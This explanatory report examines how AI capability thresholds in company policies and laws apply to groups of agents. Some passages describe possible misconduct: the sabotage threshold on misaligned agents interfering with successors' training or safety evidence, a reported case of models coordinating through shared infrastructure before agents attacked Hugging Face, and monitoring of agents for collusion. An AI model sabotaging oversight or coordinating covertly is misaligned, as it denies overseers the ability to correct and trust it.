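# Applying dangerous capability thresholds to groups of AI agents rather than single models

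## Capability thresholds, models and groups of agents

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or a law requires extra safeguards or a halt. Developers of the most advanced AI models began publishing these thresholds in 2023, mainly for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, and for AI systems that improve themselves or act without human direction. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests whether it has reached any of these thresholds. These tests usually examine a single model, but models now often run as agents. An agent is a copy of a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, and it can work with other agents.

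Suppose a developer sets a threshold at the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Its model falls short when tested because it occasionally finds a software flaw but loses track of the task before turning the flaw into a working attack. A customer then runs five hundred copies. Some read code, some check the flaws that the first group reports, and others try to combine the confirmed flaws. Together, they break in. The developer tested the model honestly and each copy is below the threshold, yet the group has the capability that the threshold was meant to catch. This example is hypothetical, and experiments would be needed to show how often anything like it happens. But it is coherent, so limiting what each model can do may not limit what people can do with many models working together.

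### The parts of a capability threshold

A capability threshold has four parts: a feared harm, an ability used as a proxy for it, a test for the ability, and a response required of the developer if the model has that ability. One example is Critical, the highest threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. The harm is a catastrophe that a single actor causes by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A model with tools reaches the threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them (programs that use a flaw) with no human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI tests for these abilities with automated benchmarks and, where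 these leave doubt, longer investigations with human experts. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI undertakes to stop further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

The response is a *trigger obligation*, a duty that begins at the threshold. It may be a duty to halt, but it may instead be a duty to test further, report, tighten security or restrict who can use the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an "if-then" structure with two judgements. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer asks whether the safeguards make it acceptable to release the model or train it further. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still go on sale, as the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025)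 makes clear.

Capability is an imperfect proxy for harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model may write large amounts of propaganda and still not supply an audience that would believe it. A *risk threshold* limits harm directly by stating how likely and how severe it may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

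Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds, such as a cap on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They find these more principled than capability thresholds. A developer could measure cyber and biological dangers in common units, such as deaths or dollars, and hold both to one standard, whereas two capability thresholds may unintentionally allow quite different levels of risk. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out which capabilities would raise the risk too much, and then base decisions mainly on capability thresholds. They also criticize companies at the time for asking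 mostly whether a capability could lead to catastrophe and seldom how likely that was, which can make a capability threshold too strict.

A *training-compute threshold* is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This number is easy to calculate, and developers can forecast it early. But compute is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Better algorithms can also give dangerous abilities to models trained with too little compute to reach the threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum says capability thresholds are popular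 because capability is closer to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

A risk threshold covers groups of agents without any change of wording, because the harm is the same whether one agent or a thousand caused it, although whoever estimates the risk has to take groups into account. A training-compute threshold doesn't cover groups, because it measures the compute a developer used to train a model, not the compute users later use to run copies of it. A capability threshold has to identify what has the capability. OpenAI's cyber threshold identifies a model with tools, but doesn't specify how many copies of it may work at once.

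### From elicitation to decision

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, followed the usual steps of a dangerous-capability evaluation. It began with *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing time. A casual trial would be misleading, because results vary greatly with these factors and with the user's skill. Safety training also distorts the results, because a refusal looks like a failure in the scores. OpenAI's policy is therefore to test a variant that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

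In ExploitBench, an automated test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into an attack. It has five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI distrusted the result because Astra's training data might have included old flaws. On one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this set too, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

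OpenAI's experts then set Astra to attack widely used, well-defended software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave the model no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The version it attacked turned out to lack some of the released product's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours. Results from Irregular, an outside security firm, were more mixed. In its tests with real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke no fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class.

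Under OpenAI's framework, results like these go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which decides without a formula whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper study. The group then advises on safeguards, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The evidence on Astra left room for judgement. The threshold requires success against many hardened systems, but the company's experts described two, and Irregular's successful attacks on browsers, phones, cloud databases and other systems did not include the best-defended targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, nevertheless placed Astra at the Critical level, the first of the company's models to reach it. The company judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later, with tighter limits on who could use its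 most advanced cyber abilities.

Developers have good reason to act before they are certain that a model has a dangerous capability. A test shows only what the testers could get out of the model in the time they had, and someone with better tools or more patience may later get more. OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. Developers therefore leave a *safety margin* between the test result at which they begin to act and the level of ability they fear. One way to create this margin is to score tests generously. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly on a 60-question biological test, below the 80% that OpenAI takes as a warning sign. Because many of the wrong answers were refusals, OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as a success. This raised the score to 90%, and the company treated the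 model as above the 80% mark.

Developers can also leave a margin by acting before a finding is settled. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had already started to isolate test environments, monitor every use of Astra as an agent, and pause internal work that fell short of the new security rules. It reached a settled finding 25 days later. Such margins cost money, which is one reason developers do not make them as wide as possible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. A margin wide enough for better prompts and longer runs may still be too narrow for a jump from one agent to several hundred.

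### Models, agents, systems and collectives

A harmless example makes it easier to see what changes in such a jump. A couple asks an AI service to plan their wedding. The *model* is the trained network, a large file of numbers that takes in text and puts out text. On its own, it can draft an invitation. An *agent* is a running copy of the model that can use tools to act over many steps. It looks up venues, writes to them, reads the replies and writes again. The *scaffold* is the software that makes this possible by giving the model a browser and an email account, keeping notes on what it has done, and reminding it of the budget. Adding the guest list, the couple's card details and an allowance of computing time produces an *assembled system*, which consists of models, scaffold, tools, data and computing budget working together as they would in use.

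If the service assigns one agent to the venue, one to the food and one to the guests' travel, and the three combine their findings, they form a *collective*, which is two or more agents that pool their work, either by design or because they found a way to communicate. All three may be copies of the same model. In that case, the couple are using one model, three agents and one assembled system, and they would learn only part of what the system can do by testing the model.

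A collective differs from a crowd in that its members use one another's results. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which several models, each adding too little danger to cross a threshold, together raise the danger considerably. Those models are a crowd, because the danger adds up across separate products, perhaps from rival companies, that have no contact with one another.

They can do so in several arrangements, the simplest of which is a set of copies working separately. For example, ten agents each draw up a seating plan without contact, and the couple keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts fail independently, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of one in twenty, 64 attempts have about a 96% chance of producing at least one success. However, copies of one model may well not fail independently.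 Extra attempts are also useful only if someone can recognise a success, which is easier for an exploit, which either works or does not, than for a seating plan, whose quality is a matter of taste. Evaluators already account for a little of the gain from repeated attempts, as with the five allowed in ExploitBench.

A more elaborate arrangement has an *orchestrator* and workers. The orchestrator is a program, an agent or a person that divides the work and combines the results. For example, one agent might break the wedding into tasks, give each to another agent, and fit the answers to the budget. OpenAI's experts allowed something similar in their tests of Astra, which ran with up to 64 subagents, helpers that work on parts of a task. The company describes no run with a single agent on the same targets. So the finding behind the model's Critical classification rests partly on work that a group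 may have done, and an outsider cannot tell how much the subagents contributed. This is the reverse of the opening puzzle, in which tests of single agents missed what a group could do.

When agents share a workspace as peers, none of them directs the others. Each wedding agent reads and edits a common file, and the travel agent moves the hotel booking when it sees that the venue has changed. This arrangement can also arise without anyone designing it. Musheno, at CSIS, cites an account of OpenAI models using shared infrastructure to coordinate while still in training, weeks before OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

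Finally, agents with different owners may deal with each other. The couple's agent haggles with the caterer's agent, which orders from a wholesaler's agent. Each owner may have tested its own agent carefully, but no owner can see the whole chain. These agents are also less clearly a collective, because they bargain as much as they cooperate. Real systems mix these arrangements. For example, an orchestrator may give the same task to ten independent copies, and one of the copies may negotiate with a stranger's agent.

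### Why the model became the unit

Capability thresholds for single models date from autumn 2023. Anthropic issued the first version of its policy on 19 September, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI followed in December with the first Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR wrote an early primer on the idea. Anthropic's original policy paired capability levels with required safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before the next level. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set their own thresholds, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on such policies. The model was the natural thing to test. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues attributed recent capability gains largely to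 the growing amount of computing used in training, and much of the danger to a few company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Training produced a fixed model that one company controlled and could test before anyone else used it. As long as most of a system's ability came from training, testing the model revealed most of that ability, and a safety margin could cover gains from other sources. Developers have since begun to look beyond the single model. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to include reports on the risk from all its deployed models together, and OpenAI wrote that August that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

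## What current company policies and laws apply their thresholds to

Most capability thresholds in company policies and laws at the end of 2026 apply to a single model. Several call for testing the model with tools and a good scaffold, and the European Union's Code of Practice lists contact with other AI systems as a source of risk. None of them specifies how many agents a test should include. The main exception is an Anthropic threshold for the speed of its own AI research, to which many agents and people contribute. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met this threshold.

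### Company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned AI systems (systems with aims their developers did not intend), and one concerns automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5.1 model includes results from several hacking tests. The five hundred copies in the opening example would therefore not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds just by breaking into a computer system.

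Each threshold begins with the words "AI systems". Anthropic does not define the term, which could easily include a scaffold and several agents, but the details tend to refer to the model. The threshold for novel weapons, for example, concerns what a well-resourced team could accomplish "using the model" when it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic says the team might have millions of dollars and include recent PhDs from top programmes, but does not say how much AI it has, so a tester could satisfy the wording with one copy of the model or with a thousand.

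The sabotage threshold depends on how people use an AI system as well as on what it can do. It applies to systems that are "highly relied on", have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and are moderately capable of acting independently and deceptively. A company could therefore cross it without training anything new, by giving its existing agents more access. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where agents could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence on whether those successors are safe. Of the policy's thresholds for misuse and sabotage, this one comes closest to covering an assembled system. It remains unclear whether the threshold would cover agents that could carry out the sabotage only by working together.

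Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February and publishes them every three to six months. They cover released models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. These include, at a minimum, any internal model in use for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", so the scale of use can bring a model into the report. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A better scaffold, or a hundredfold increase in the number of copies, would not by itself require a separate analysis and would normally wait for the next report. The 2024 version of the policy did account for improvements made after training. It called for a full assessment after either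 six months of such improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agentic systems separately from models. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025 partly because AI systems were becoming "increasingly agentic". The framework applies to each frontier model the company plans to release and to any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also applies to changes in how the company offers an existing model if they make the earlier assessment out of date. OpenAI may therefore have to assess a system built around a model it has already assessed.

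The thresholds are still worded for a model. OpenAI describes its Critical level for cyberattacks as one that "a model reaches". OpenAI allowed subagents in its tests of Astra, but this wording doesn't require them, so an evaluator could test one agent against the same threshold and honestly report a weaker result.

A new version may change this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI wrote the same day that the changes would bring safeguards together across training and deployment, and take better account of the environments in which future models operate. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published. In the meantime, OpenAI has added internal rules outside the framework. Automated monitors now examine the full sequence of activity in all reinforcement learning (training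 by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. These rules cover every agent in a group that trains or takes tests with tools, but OpenAI does not describe comparing separate runs to check whether their agents are working together.

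The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The framework refers to models and systems, and the company tries to give a model suitable scaffolding during tests so that the results reflect what people are likely to build with it. This describes the purpose of elicitation better than a bare instruction to test the model, but it lets the evaluator decide how large a system to test. Google DeepMind assesses new models before release and again after a meaningful gain in capability. It also reviews large-scale internal use once a model has reached one of the levels for AI research, because a model that speeds up research can be dangerous before it is released.

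### Laws and government frameworks

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that any model above its training-compute threshold qualifies. Regulators can also consider a model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use, but the classification still applies to the individual model.

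The Safety and Security chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, comes closer to dealing with groups. Evaluators must match the scaffold and tools they expect in real use and the elicitation a relevant attacker could manage. The chapter's list of risk sources includes access to other AI systems as tools, the ability to run work in parallel, interactions with other AI systems, a model's tendency to collude with them, and the possibility that AI systems will fail to coordinate or come into conflict. So a company that plans to sell a product in which many agents cooperate would have good reason to test the model in that arrangement. But the Code requires companies to define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and it does not require a general test of what a group can do.

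The Code is also more specific than the company policies about when an assessment goes out of date. A signatory assesses a model before putting it on the market and runs lighter evaluations at chosen points during its life. It must update its report if it has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained tools, can use more computing time, or is part of different products. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months. The Act mainly regulates models on the market and deals less with use inside the company. A recital partly exempts models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

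California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish how they decide whether such a model has capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. They must report on a new or substantially modified model when they deploy it, but running more unmodified copies does not count as modifying the model. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and normally send the state a summary every three months. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach and also uses the frontier model as its unit.

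Companies therefore have to reconcile the units their own policies cover with those the law covers. OpenAI published a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It depends on legal compute thresholds, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not. An agentic system could thus fall under OpenAI's own policy while the law covers only the model inside it.

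The US voluntary framework of 2026 also covers models. A June executive order called for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government tests models in groups.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

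Anthropic set a threshold for AI research because faster progress could bring all the other dangers sooner than people can prepare for them. It has changed the wording repeatedly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at the point when "a model could compress" two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. In July it revised the threshold again so that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if AI was the only thing preventing a much steeper slowdown. In that case there would be less reason to expect the acceleration to feed on itself. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

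The difficulty was already apparent when Anthropic assessed one model at a time. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out" a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. METR (2026) then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR criticized a staff survey for its poorly framed questions and overly small sample, and Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

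Anthropic can meet the current threshold through *substitution* or *acceleration*. Substitution means that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Acceleration requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the pace that would occur without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing or general productivity, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

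A company might double its researchers' output and still fall well short of the threshold, which is doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, one year would bring as much progress as two such years, or 9 × 9 = 81. If computing still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

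METR has produced the most detailed outside evidence on whether this is happening. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess the risk from each company "as an entity" instead of from a single model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published a year later, took a similar approach. Over eleven weeks, a small team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace.

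That estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations from METR for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent gains look larger, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

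METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Even if the central estimates of the overall speedup and AI's share of it are both right, they do not quite establish the doubling that Anthropic's policy requires. If the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and the present pace is only about 1.7 times that. This calculation assumes that the effects of the different causes add together, which they may not, but it shows that the pace can double without AI having doubled it.

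Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in the summer is also disputed. The company's public Risk Report of August put the acceleration due to AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but the company found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

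On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company explained that it had relied on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not on anything it had seen current models do. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had said with some uncertainty that it did not think this model met the threshold. METR (2026) also evaluated the model and thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. These findings are compatible because a company can expect its research to accelerate enough to meet the threshold without having a model that could replace its researchers.

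The policy sensibly allows Anthropic to act on expectations, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously failed to recognise a significant acceleration until after it happened. But a decision based on expectations is hard to check. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this material could help other developers move faster.

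### Whether the research threshold applies to a collective

In practice, the research threshold already covers much of what a collective can do. Replacing Anthropic's entire research staff would take a great many running copies of a model, and they would have to use one another's results, as the staff do now. The acceleration condition also covers groups, because it concerns the combined result of all the company's work. If Anthropic sped up its research only by adding agents or finding a better orchestrator, the speedup would count towards the threshold even though the model was the same.

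But the threshold does not distinguish a collective from many separate agents. A thousand researchers, each working with one assistant, might double the pace of progress even if the assistants never exchanged results and so never formed a collective. People and computing also contribute to the pace, and no one has shown how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from agents pooling their work. The threshold is best described as applying to the company's whole research operation, which may contain one collective, many or none.

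OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds but tie them more closely to a model. One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is that it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. One of Google DeepMind's levels applies when using a model in AI development has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates. Both companies would have to decide how much of a shared result to attribute to the model.

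Anthropic's policy still attaches some duties to a single "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. For example, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. The definition suits a model that could replace the research staff, but it works less well when several models, many agents and the staff accelerate research together, since perhaps no one model crosses the threshold. This already matters because Anthropic has met the threshold but does not think that Mythos 5.2 has. It could classify a future model as highly capable, or argue that no model yet qualifies. The same reports may receive external review either way, because Anthropic's general plans for the threshold also include it. But its promise to delay development if it has a clear lead applies only when it has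 a highly capable model or will soon develop one.

A threshold of this kind would also be hard to write for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic can measure the pace of its own research because the work takes place inside the company, produces a steady series of results and is not harmful in itself. It has no comparable series for attacks by its customers. Waiting for damage to increase would also reveal a dangerous group of agents too late, since a developer needs to know what the group could do before anyone uses it for harm.

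### The units compared

The table shows what each policy or law applies its thresholds to and when a developer must reassess. "Groups" means any provision on scaffolds, other AI systems or multiple agents.

| Text | Unit | Groups | Internal use | New assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, thresholds for weapons and sabotage | "AI systems", with details about the model | No number of agents; sabotage depends partly on access | Covers models with significantly greater risks | Every 3–6 months; sooner for a riskier or much more capable model |
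| Anthropic, threshold for research | Research staff replaced, or pace of progress | Includes joint results without separating them | Central | Same schedule; expected acceleration counts |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Model; agentic systems also in scope | No number of agents | Includes important internal agents | New model, major agentic system or significant change in deployment |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Models and systems | Tests use suitable scaffolding | Large-scale use after a research level is reached | Before release; after a meaningful gain in capability |
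| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model with systemic risk | Scaffolds, tools, interactions and collusion | Limited, but development is covered | Before release; after material changes; at least every 6 months for top models |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | No group test | Regular summaries of risk | New or substantially modified model |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | No group test | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
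| US voluntary framework | Model | Not public | Not public | Before release |

The most obvious gap is that the policies don't specify how many agents to test or how much compute they may use. Two evaluators can therefore follow the same policy and reach different decisions about the same model. Instructions to use a good scaffold only partly help, because a scaffold that suits one agent may still reveal little about what that agent could do with several hundred others.

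It is also unclear what should happen when a group grows. Suppose a customer goes from running five copies of a released model to running five hundred. California's law requires no new report from the developer, because the model has not changed. Anthropic's next Risk Report might discuss the larger group, but it could be months away. OpenAI's framework would require a reassessment if the change came from OpenAI's own major agentic system or new deployment conditions, but it does not clearly cover a system that a customer builds. The EU's Code would give the developer the strongest reason to update its assessment, provided the developer learned of the change and considered it material.

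Current thresholds are even harder to apply to groups whose members come from different companies. The Code directs signatories' attention to interactions with other companies' systems, but each signatory reports on its own model and none has a duty to assess the whole group. A company-wide assessment like METR's would not cover such a group either.

The broadest unit in the table applies to developers' own research, the activity they can observe most closely. For cyberattacks and weapons, where the dangerous group may belong to a customer or a thief, the unit is usually still the model. Companies can include groups in these tests, but readers can't tell from the policy alone whether they did.

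## What makes a capability belong to the group

Whether a capability belongs to the group depends on what the evaluator compares the group with. The five hundred copies in the opening example seem to have a capability that no single copy has, but they also use far more computing than one copy does in a test. One agent with that much computing might break in too.

### Collective gain and the matched baseline

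*Collective gain* is the collective's success rate minus that of the best single agent with the same total budget. For a computing budget B:

collective gain at B = success rate of the collective at B − success rate of the best single agent at B

The comparison run, in which one agent gets the group's whole budget, is called the *matched baseline*. If the group succeeds in 70% of its runs and the single agent in 55%, the collective gain is 15 percentage points. The gain can be negative, because agents use part of their budget on messages and can mislead one another. It can also change with the budget. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* that communicating teams could do worse than isolated agents on small budgets and better on large ones, so a figure for collective gain means little without the budget.

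The baseline matters because a group can have a high success rate that one agent would match with the same number of attempts. For example, an agent might succeed at a task 2% of the time. If 200 copies try independently, without communicating, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98.2%. One agent making 200 fresh attempts in a row would have the same chance, so the collective gain is zero. If shared blind spots made the 200 copies behave like only 20 independent ones, the figure would fall to 33%, but the single agent's chance would fall in the same way.

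Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, re-examined an experiment in which students worked on puzzles alone or in groups of four. On one river-crossing puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals succeeded, compared with 3 of 5 groups. Many social scientists took such results as evidence that discussion helps. Lorge and Solomon calculated that a group would succeed 46% of the time if it only needed one member who could solve the puzzle alone. With just five groups, the difference between 46% and the observed 60% could easily be chance. On a second puzzle, none of the 21 individuals succeeded but three of the five groups did, which this model could not explain. Hoppe later used the same model in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* as a baseline for judging whether interaction adds anything.

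An evaluator can use either isolated copies or one agent with the whole budget as the baseline. When time doesn't matter, the single agent should do at least as well as the copies, because it can make their attempts one after another or use the budget better. That is why the definition refers to the *best* single agent. A single agent in one very long session can be a weak baseline. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, on one task, doubling a session from 6 to 12 hours barely raised the average score. So the evaluator should also let the agent start afresh, keep notes and submit its best result.

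There is even a theoretical argument that a group cannot beat a well-equipped single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that many reported gains from groups come from comparisons in which the group used more computing. They then let C stand for everything in one agent's context (the text it can take into account), M for the messages that members of a group pass on, and Y for the right answer. Because the group derives M from C, the messages can't hold more information about the answer than the full context does:

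I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent with the full context could write the same messages itself and then answer as the group would, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the group's.

The inequality is sound, but it assumes that one agent can use its whole context well. Tran and Kiela note that real models lose track of details in long or noisy contexts, so a well-designed group may recover information that a single agent misses. The argument also assumes a fixed body of information, but agents exploring a computer network collect new information, perhaps more than one context can hold. A group may therefore outperform a single agent, but an evaluator has to demonstrate this against a strong baseline.

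### Money, tokens and elapsed time

Two runs can match in one kind of budget and differ widely in another. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, are a convenient measure of computing when every agent runs the same model, but evaluators may count different tokens. Tran and Kiela match only the tokens used for intermediate reasoning and leave out prompts and final answers. A group whose members each read the same long instructions could match a single agent on this count and still use more computing.

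Evaluators can use cost to compare groups and single agents that run different models. Wang and colleagues estimate that a team of ten agents running a small open model costs about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The best single agent for that money may therefore run a different model from the group's. A developer studying how much its own model gains from working in a group should use the same model for the group and the single agent. An evaluator asking what a criminal could do with $10,000 should compare the group with the best single agent that $10,000 would buy.

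*SquidAgent* (2026) calculates the elapsed time for parallel subtasks as the time of the slowest one, plus the time agents spend rediscovering what others already know and fitting their results together. Ten agents will therefore usually need more than a tenth of the time one agent needs. In Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues' *AgentDiscover* (2026), four parallel agents were faster but no cheaper. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), runs with several agents used about half as many tokens as single-agent runs (63,000 against 121,000) but took longer. The two kinds of run had different tasks, so this comparison can't show which arrangement is better, only that one can use fewer tokens yet take longer.

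### Where groups fall among non-model gains

Grouping agents is one of several ways to get more capability from a model without improving the model itself. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call these improvements *non-model gains* and distinguish three main kinds. *Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model runs. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. *Systems gain* comes from additions such as tools, better prompts and scaffolds. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. *Asset gain* comes from resources that the model's developers and testers did not have, such as classified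 data or restricted hardware.

Goemans and colleagues also describe *diffusion effects*, the combined effects of many AI systems in wide use. These can include a "collective capability" that nobody could predict from a single model. Their examples are closer to harms than skills: a subtle flaw that spreads everywhere because most people use the same model, or a failure in one financial agent that causes failures in others. They also expect robot bodies and continued learning after release to become more important sources of gain.

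Capability gains from groups of agents fall under several categories rather than one of their own. Running more isolated copies produces an inference gain. An orchestrator that links the copies is part of a scaffold, so it produces a systems gain. If one member has access to a classified database, the group may also have an asset gain. Agents with different owners that interact in a market fall under diffusion effects.

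Collective gain does not correspond to any single one of these categories. The matched baseline gives the lone agent the same computing budget as the group, which removes the inference gain. The lone agent should also have the group's tools. If every member of a group has a debugger, much of the group's success may be a systems gain that one agent with a debugger would share. A group can therefore do far better than the bare model without any collective gain.

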